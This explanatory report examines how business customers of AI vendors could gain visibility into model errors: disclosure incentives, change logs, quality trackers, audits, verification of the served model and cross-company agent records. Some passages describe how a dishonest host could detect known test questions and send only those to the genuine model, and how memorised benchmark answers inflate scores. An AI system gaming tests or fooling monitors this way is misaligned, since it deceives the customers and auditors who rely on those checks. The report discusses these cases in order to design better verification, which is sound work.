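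Vendors that perform well have a reason to disclose it. Suppose four vendors have error rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10%. If none of them publishes its rate, buyers assume each has the average of 4.75%, so the best vendor gains by publishing its 1%. Buyers then expect an average of 6% from the other three, so the vendor with 3% gains by publishing too. The remaining two average 7.5%, so the vendor with 5% also publishes, and buyers can infer that the last vendor has the highest error rate.

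This works only if vendors know their own error rates, count errors the same way and can prove their figures, and if buyers treat silence as a bad sign. None of these conditions can be taken for granted in claims handling. A vendor that honestly reports a 3% error rate may lose the sale to one that reports nothing, or to one that reports 0.5% on easier cases.

Unlike the buyers in Akerlof's model, real buyers can run trials, talk to other customers and cancel next year. Makers of business products also topped the 2025 transparency index, which suggests that openness can be good for business. Akerlof's argument is strongest for errors too rare to show up in a trial, which is where buyers most need the vendor's figures.

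### Customers get what they refuse to buy without

Vendors appear to gain something from transparency, since they have built so many logging tools. Within about a year, OpenAI rebuilt its conversation logs, and Anthropic added transcripts of work sessions and a way to check prompts before the model receives them. They probably did this because customers' security and legal departments demanded it. These departments can often block a purchase, and before signing they can check whether a product keeps logs, but not how often it fails.

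Logging may have grown for reasons other than customer pressure. Vendors already record many of these events to run their services, so exporting them is relatively cheap, and a log of who opened a chat contains nothing unflattering about the model. The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day storage rule is better evidence of customers' power, because Anthropic announced a replacement rule within three months. No comparable group of customers appears to have refused to buy a model until its developer published error rates for their kind of work.

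Smaller customers have much less influence. An insurance broker with 40 seats usually accepts the vendor's standard terms online and has nobody to negotiate with. The broker benefits when large customers win a feature that the vendor then offers to everyone, though it may have to buy a more expensive plan. It doesn't benefit when a bank wins a private briefing on known failures.

### Terms that restrict tests

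Customers could partly make up for vendors' silence by publishing their own test results, but software contracts have sometimes prevented this. In the 1980s the computer scientist David DeWitt published tests in which Oracle's database did badly, and Oracle responded by adding a ban on publishing such tests to its licence. Lawyers still call these terms DeWitt clauses. Milder terms allow publication on certain conditions. In 2025, AWS's service terms required anyone who published a test to disclose everything needed to repeat it and to let AWS test the publisher's own products in return. It is reasonable to require that a test be repeatable, but an insurer that ran its test on policyholders' files couldn't release those files to comply.

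A ban on using a model's answers to train a competing model is a different restriction, and it doesn't stop an insurer from reporting how often the model was wrong. But a large evaluation can look like distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic lists high volume, repetitive prompts and a narrow subject as signs of distillation, and a tester who sends thousands of similar insurance claims would show all three. An insurer with a single account is unlikely to be mistaken for a network of hundreds of accounts, but an independent tester that works at scale should tell the vendor in advance.

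### When the supplier's supplier is silent

An application maker can't pass on information that its own supplier never disclosed. In an extreme example from Anthropic's September report, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as the work of its own Kimi models. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but it could see the requests because they arrived on its own servers. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers.

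Any company that built a product on Kimi during that period could have told its customers, in good faith, that Kimi wrote the answers. Its tests might have measured Claude instead, and its list of companies that handled customer data would have been wrong. The forwarded requests included internal code and working login credentials from several major Chinese companies. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also forwarded requests from selected users of outside coding tools.

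More often, the application maker doesn't have the information. It signs the developer's standard contract, gets the same public system card as everyone else, and has too little business to demand more. If the insurer asks how the underlying model handles contradictory clauses, the maker may truthfully answer that it doesn't know. A useful follow-up is whether the maker has tested its own product for this, because it can do that without the developer's permission.

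### Tools that customers leave off

Some information is missing because some customers never turn on the activity logs and reasoning summaries available to them, or never evaluate the agents they run.

There are sensible reasons to leave a tool off, such as storage costs or staff privacy. Often, though, nobody is responsible for the tool. The engineers who built the claims agent manage its speed and cost, the security team watches for stolen passwords, and the claims department assumes that the other two are checking the decisions. A purchasing checklist can make this worse if it requires a SOC 2 report but doesn't cover who will read the logs.

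Customers also keep their own failures quiet. An insurer that finds 8% of its AI agent's refusals were wrong has to consider how its regulator and policyholders' lawyers might respond before it tells anyone, including the vendor. If 50 insurers each discovered that the same model misread the same clause and none reported it, the developer wouldn't know about the problem, and the next insurer would buy the model without a warning.

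## What would give business customers more visibility?

Customers, researchers and some developers have suggested ways to close these gaps, but little of the groundwork exists. In 2025 the US standards agency, NIST, held three workshops on monitoring AI after its release. About 200 outside experts took part, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants lacked trusted standards for this work, were often unsure what to measure, and couldn't see what outside suppliers' applications did with their data. The report sets no rules, so the remedies have to come from elsewhere.

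### Test reports for a particular kind of work

A vendor could publish error rates for the work its customers do. An entry for a claims tool might read: "1,000 valid storm-damage claims, 21 wrongly refused (2.1%, 95% interval 1.3% to 3.2%)". The vendor would also state the version, instructions and search tools used, and how it defined an error. It would repeat the test after each change to the model or the harness.

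*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a similar rule for programming tests: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include the results of any audit, requirements that the tests assume but don't state, checks for leaked questions, and a second score on the questions without known faults. OpenAI's experience supports the idea. It released SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Ganhotra considers this the most visible case of a wider problem with leaked questions and wrong answer keys.

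The second score can help detect memorised answers. Suppose 100 of 500 tasks have known faults. If a model passes 400 tasks overall but only 300 of the 400 without known faults, it must have passed all 100 faulty ones, which suggests that it had memorised the expected answers.

Participants in the NIST workshops said that the right measure depends heavily on how a company uses the system. A vendor's reported error rate of 2.1% could be 6% on the insurer's older, badly scanned policies. The vendor could reduce this problem by publishing sample cases and its scoring code with the results, so that the insurer can rerun the test on its own documents. It should keep other cases hidden, ideally held by an outside tester.

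If two experts spend ten minutes each on every case, 1,000 cases take about 330 hours. After that, repeating the test takes little more than the time needed to run the model. Such a report could have shown the insurer that the model misreads exclusion clauses, but not that a policy in the insurer's own database was outdated.

### A public log of changes to the product

Vendors could also publish a dated entry whenever they change a product's hidden instructions, default settings or routing. One workshop participant said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check new features against company policy before they go live. All 13 developers in the 2025 transparency index published a change log for their main model. But such a log may not cover the harness, where Anthropic made the three changes that worsened Claude Code in spring 2026.

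With a fuller log, the risk officer could check the date of a disputed summary against the entries. If the handler had used one of the affected products on 17 April 2026, the officer would have seen that Anthropic had told the model the day before to write shorter answers. The log would have been less clear about the bug of 26 March, because its entry would have described the single deletion of old reasoning that the engineers intended, not the repeated deletion that customers got. It would still have given an investigator a date to start from.

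Anthropic and xAI have set partial precedents. Anthropic publishes the instructions for its Claude chat apps, and xAI began publishing those for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after unwelcome changes to them. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents that year in which Grok ran with instructions altered by rogue employees or bad updates. A rogue employee won't log a change, so the software that deploys changes should log them automatically.

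Vendors can fairly object that disclosing the full text of their instructions would help attackers and competitors. A log entry could omit the text and give only the date, the part of the product that changed and the measured effect on the vendor's test results. Too much detail would also make the log useless, as happened with OpenAI's configuration code. A better system would number only the changes that might affect answers and attach the current number to each answer. Two customers in different experiments could then tell that they had used different versions.

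### Daily trackers and quality dashboards

Alongside a log of the vendor's changes, a tracker can measure whether the answers got worse. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes an independent tracker called LiveNerf. The project first put 2,336 science, mathematics and general knowledge questions to Claude Opus 5.5, four times each. The model got about 97% of them always right or always wrong. Such questions reveal little about small changes, so LiveNerf kept 78 that the model sometimes solved. It has asked them every day since late September 2026, through one fixed version of Claude Code.

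| Period | Correct answers | Change from the first ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | 58.4% | |
| Days 11–20 | 59.2% | +0.7 ± 1.8 points |
| Days 21–30 | 57.1% | −1.5 ± 1.8 points |

Neither change reached the threshold that NinjaHawk had fixed in advance. The figures after the ± are standard errors, which can be used to estimate how large a change the tracker could detect. At the project's 99% confidence level, a change has to be about 3.4 standard errors, or about 6.2 points, to have an 80% chance of detection. This is close to the project's own figure of 6.6 points. LiveNerf would miss a 3-point drop about four times in five.

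This makes the tracker seem less sensitive than it is, because the 78 questions are the ones most likely to change. If the answers to all the other questions stayed the same, a 6.6-point drop on these 78 would lower the score on the original 2,336 by only about 0.2 points.

The design is sound in other ways. NinjaHawk publishes the raw logs, and asking the same questions each day cuts the standard error from about 2.5 points to 1.8. But comparing a new ten-day period with the first one 36 times a year, with a 1% risk of error each time, gives a roughly 30% chance of at least one false alarm. In a review of 80 questions, about 30 were ambiguous and eight had answer keys that looked wrong, and a wrong key can make a model lose points when it improves.

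NinjaHawk also tested the tracker by making known changes. Lowering the reasoning effort from high to medium cut the amount of text the model produced by 26%, while accuracy fell by 4.2 points with a standard error of 3.9. Replacing Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5 cut the text by about 23%, but the tracker's accuracy scores did not reliably distinguish the two models. Token counts may therefore give an earlier warning than test scores, and any company can collect them from its own traffic.

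The insurer would have learned little about storm damage from LiveNerf, since none of its questions involves an insurance policy. LiveNerf also keeps the version of Claude Code constant, so it could miss a change that arrives with a new version. A group of insurers could apply the same method to their own work. If 20 of them each contributed ten anonymised claims that the agent sometimes gets wrong, they would have a panel of 200 claims and could share the cost.

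Developers of open-weight models have a reason to publish their own comparisons of hosts, because a careless host damages the model's reputation. Moonshot AI compared companies that host its Kimi K2 model, and *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some reached only 61 to 72% similarity to a reference version on a rough measure of tool use. A developer of a closed model could publish a dashboard of its own daily scores. Anthropic has already promised to run quality evaluations continuously, so publishing the results should add little cost.

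A vendor's dashboard would show tests the vendor chose, and an outside tracker with fixed public questions is open to cheating. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest provider could recognise known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Trackers should therefore keep some questions private and send them from ordinary accounts.

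### Notices to affected customers, and contracts that cover quality

When a vendor discovers that a fault has made its answers worse, it could tell the affected customers. The most useful notice would list the identifiers of each customer's affected requests. Anthropic's report on the faults of August 2025 gave dates and percentages but no identifiers. Suppose the insurer's claims agent handled 110 claims on 31 August. The insurer would have to review all of them without identifiers, but only about 18 with them, even if the day's peak rate of 16% had applied all day.

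Customers also need a way to report problems. Rao and colleagues quote a participant who did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a security flaw. They add that each incident database uses its own criteria, and that participants thought monitoring depends too much on news coverage. A central body could collect customers' reports, notice that several insurers had trouble with the same clause, and warn the rest. Privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent companies from sharing activity logs, but a warning needs only the policy wording, the model's name and the date.

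A vendor could send a provisional notice first and a confirmed one later, since early notices might often be wrong. Anthropic saw complaints rise on 29 August 2025 without knowing the cause, and a notice that day could have alarmed customers whose answers were fine. Even a notice three weeks late lets the insurer reopen claims before policyholders give up.

Service agreements could give vendors a financial reason to look for errors in their AI's answers. These contracts commonly promise a level of uptime and give the customer a credit if the service is unavailable for too long, but not if its answers are wrong. A quality clause would add a regular test. For example, the two sides could agree on 1,000 claims with known answers, on which the AI agent scores 95%, and retest it on them every month with the same instructions. The vendor would owe a credit if the score fell below 93%.

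If the claims were independent and nothing had changed, chance alone would trigger the credit in about 0.2% of tests. If accuracy had fallen to 92%, the test would trigger it about 87% of the time. The clause is therefore statistically workable, though the vendor would insist on controlling for anything the insurer changes, such as its policy database. The credit would be small, at $2,000 for a 10% credit on a monthly bill of $20,000. The test would matter more than the money because both sides would have agreed in advance to accept its result.

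### Auditors with access to the developer's records

Neither customers nor outside auditors who can only send prompts can measure how carefully a developer tests its models. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues for giving auditors two further kinds of access. The first is to the model's weights and internal calculations, which lets an auditor search more effectively for inputs that cause failures, study what produced an answer, and retrain the model to see what it might do after modification. The second is to the developer's documents, data and internal test results, which help the auditor decide what to test and may describe faults that 10,000 test prompts would miss.

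*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators still get only black-box access. It proposes independent audits, at four levels of assurance, of whole companies that develop the most capable models, but its cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit could detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions and some internal information | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | $300,000–600,000 |
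| 2 | Months; deeper technical access, internal records and staff interviews | Cherry-picked test results; staff ignoring company policy | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years; full access to models and records, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment | Up to several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; several independent teams and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception by a well-funded company | Up to several million dollars a year |

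In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the first level achievable and expected the second to be achievable by mid-2026 if companies invested in it. They considered the upper two not yet feasible. They cite the evaluation group METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first audits at level 1.

A level 2 audit would help the insurer. The auditor would repeat some of the developer's tests and confirm that customers get the model the developer tested. The auditor could also check whether Anthropic runs the continuous quality evaluations it promised. If the developer had 10,000 business customers, a $1 million audit would cost $100 per customer. A company that builds on an audited model might also get better terms for its own liability cover.

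The audit would not supply an error rate for claims. The proposal focuses on serious harm, such as cyberattacks, stolen data and destructive accidents, and it covers developers of the most capable models, not every company that builds applications on them. A finding can become misleading within days if the developer changes a filter or a routing rule. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list its assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

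Auditors also have an incentive to please a company that pays them. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose financial auditors failed to prevent disaster. They propose publishing financial ties, requiring waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, creating a public body to supervise auditors, and, from level 3, having someone other than the developer pay for the audit. These measures would help, but the developer could still pay at the first two levels, the only ones likely soon.

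The head of Anthropic wants Congress to require outside scrutiny of AI developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law based on five principles, including testing and auditing, and "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. They could see decisions as staff make them, which a yearly audit can't. However, Amodei's main concerns are catastrophic risks and the speed of AI development, so better information about ordinary errors would be at most a by-product.

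The proposal's prospects are uncertain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that it was poorly received outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and could pass a bill, but that the White House may resist it.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. That conflict of interest is a good reason not to let Anthropic design the rules alone, but it doesn't justify keeping evaluators out. For customers, the important details are who chooses the evaluators and whether they can publish their findings without the developer's consent.

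### Proof of which model ran

An audit might confirm that a developer normally serves the right model, but the insurer may want proof for one particular answer. Tests that use only the text of answers are too weak for this. Cai and colleagues trained software to distinguish the output of four models from that of compressed versions, and it did no better than guessing. They also tried using Gao and colleagues' sampling test to detect a host that secretly used a compressed model. When the host used the compressed model for only 20% of answers, the test flagged it about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest host.

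Cai and colleagues suggest using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't secretly read or alter. The chip calculates a hash of the software and weights loaded into it and signs the result. If the developer or an auditor has published the hash of the approved model, the customer can check that the two match before sending a prompt. The customer never sees the weights, so the method could work for closed models.

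Secure hardware slows the model much less than a purely mathematical proof would. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a small Llama model, so a 300-token answer would take about nine days. But the vendor has to install suitable hardware and route every request through it. The signature proves only what was loaded, so the check will still succeed if the approved software contains a bug like those on Anthropic's servers in 2025.

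Karvonen and colleagues propose a cheaper method, Token-DiFR, in which a checker recomputes the answer. To choose each token, common software adds a random number to the model's score for every candidate and picks the one with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can calculate almost the same totals. For each token, the checker works out the gap

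δ = (*s*ᵥ + *T* × *g*ᵥ) − (*s*ₕ + *T* × *g*ₕ)

Here *s* is the model's score, *g* the random number and *T* the temperature. The letter v marks the token the checker's copy picks, and h marks the one the host returned.

Suppose the temperature is 1. "Covered" has a score of 5.0 and a random number of 0.3, for a total of 5.3, and "excluded" has 4.2 and 1.4, for a total of 5.6, so the checker's copy picks "excluded". The gap is zero if the host also returned "excluded" and 0.3 if it returned "covered". Small differences in rounding can reverse a near-tie, so one small gap doesn't prove that the host ran a different model, but a different model will produce more and larger gaps.

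In experiments on three open-weight models, more than 98% of tokens matched when the host was honest. Token-DiFR identified a 4-bit version of a model almost perfectly within 300 tokens, while subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000. The host does no extra work, and checking 5,000 tokens costs a few cents at most. The method was less reliable for one model when the host and the checker used different chips. Customers can already use the method without a seed by setting the temperature to zero, but a dishonest host could then run the model properly only at that setting.

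Checking a model with Token-DiFR requires its weights, so the insurer could use it on a rented open-weight model but not on Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers can use it on their own traffic. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault, much like one of Anthropic's bugs, in which 1% of tokens were chosen without regard to the model's scores. Token-DiFR detected the fault on a Llama model.

An auditor with access to the weights could offer the same check to customers of closed models. The insurer would submit the saved prompt, answer and seed from the refused claim, and the auditor would report whether the named model had produced that answer. The auditor would also need the hidden reasoning, because every token in the answer depends on it. A match would rule out a substituted model, and the officer could then check the policy database.

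### Records that follow an agent between companies

Suppose the claims agent asks an outside surveyor's agent for a damage report, and the surveyor's agent uses a weather service. Each company's trace has its own identifiers, so if the report described the wrong house, the officer would have to ask both companies to search their records by time and address.

Under a common standard, each agent would carry a signed identifier showing which company is responsible for it, its version and whose authority it acts under. The agents would also pass on one task number, which every company would save with its part of the trace. The officer could then use that number to request the exact records for the storm-damage claim and to link the agent's decision to the handler's chat in the workspace assistant.

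Some of the components needed for more visibility exist. Rao and colleagues point to a proposal by South and colleagues to give agents their own credentials by extending OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for letting one application act for a user in another. But Rao and colleagues report that agent identifiers are neither standardised nor mature. Hidden marks in an agent's text are a poor substitute because a hostile user can easily remove them.

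Identifiers also create a privacy risk. Even if the number reveals nothing, the times and details of an agent's actions could identify the person it worked for. The companies could use a new number for each task, keep the content in their own systems, and release it only for a named dispute. That would protect policyholders reasonably well, but it only works if every company in the chain keeps its records long enough. A signed identifier also proves only who sent a message, so the surveyor's agent could still sign a report about the wrong house.

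### Costs, and who would have to act

| Proposal | What it would reveal | Main cost | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test reports by task | Error rates for a described kind of work | About 330 hours of expert time per 1,000 cases | Developers and application makers |
| Public change logs | When instructions, settings or routing changed | Staff time; some risk of helping attackers | Vendors |
| Trackers and dashboards | Whether scores on fixed questions fell | Running the model daily; checking the questions | Independent testers, groups of customers, vendors |
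| Notices and quality clauses | Which requests a fault affected; whether agreed quality held | Investigation, monthly tests and credits | Vendors, and customers when they negotiate |
| Independent audits | Whether the developer's tests and practices match its claims | $300,000 to several million dollars | Developers and auditors; lawmakers if audits become compulsory |
| Proof of the model | Whether the named model produced an answer | New hardware, or a few cents per recomputed sample | Hosts, developers and auditors |
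| Records across companies | Which agent did what, and for whom | Agreeing on a standard; storing records | Standards bodies and every company in the chain |

The insurer can ask for some of these when it renews a contract: dated notices of changes, the identifiers of requests affected by a fault, and a monthly test on agreed claims. None of the three requires new technology. A small customer is unlikely to get them alone, but an industry association could write one standard clause for all its members. Audits and proof of the model will take longer, because developers would have to let outsiders see or verify systems they now keep closed.
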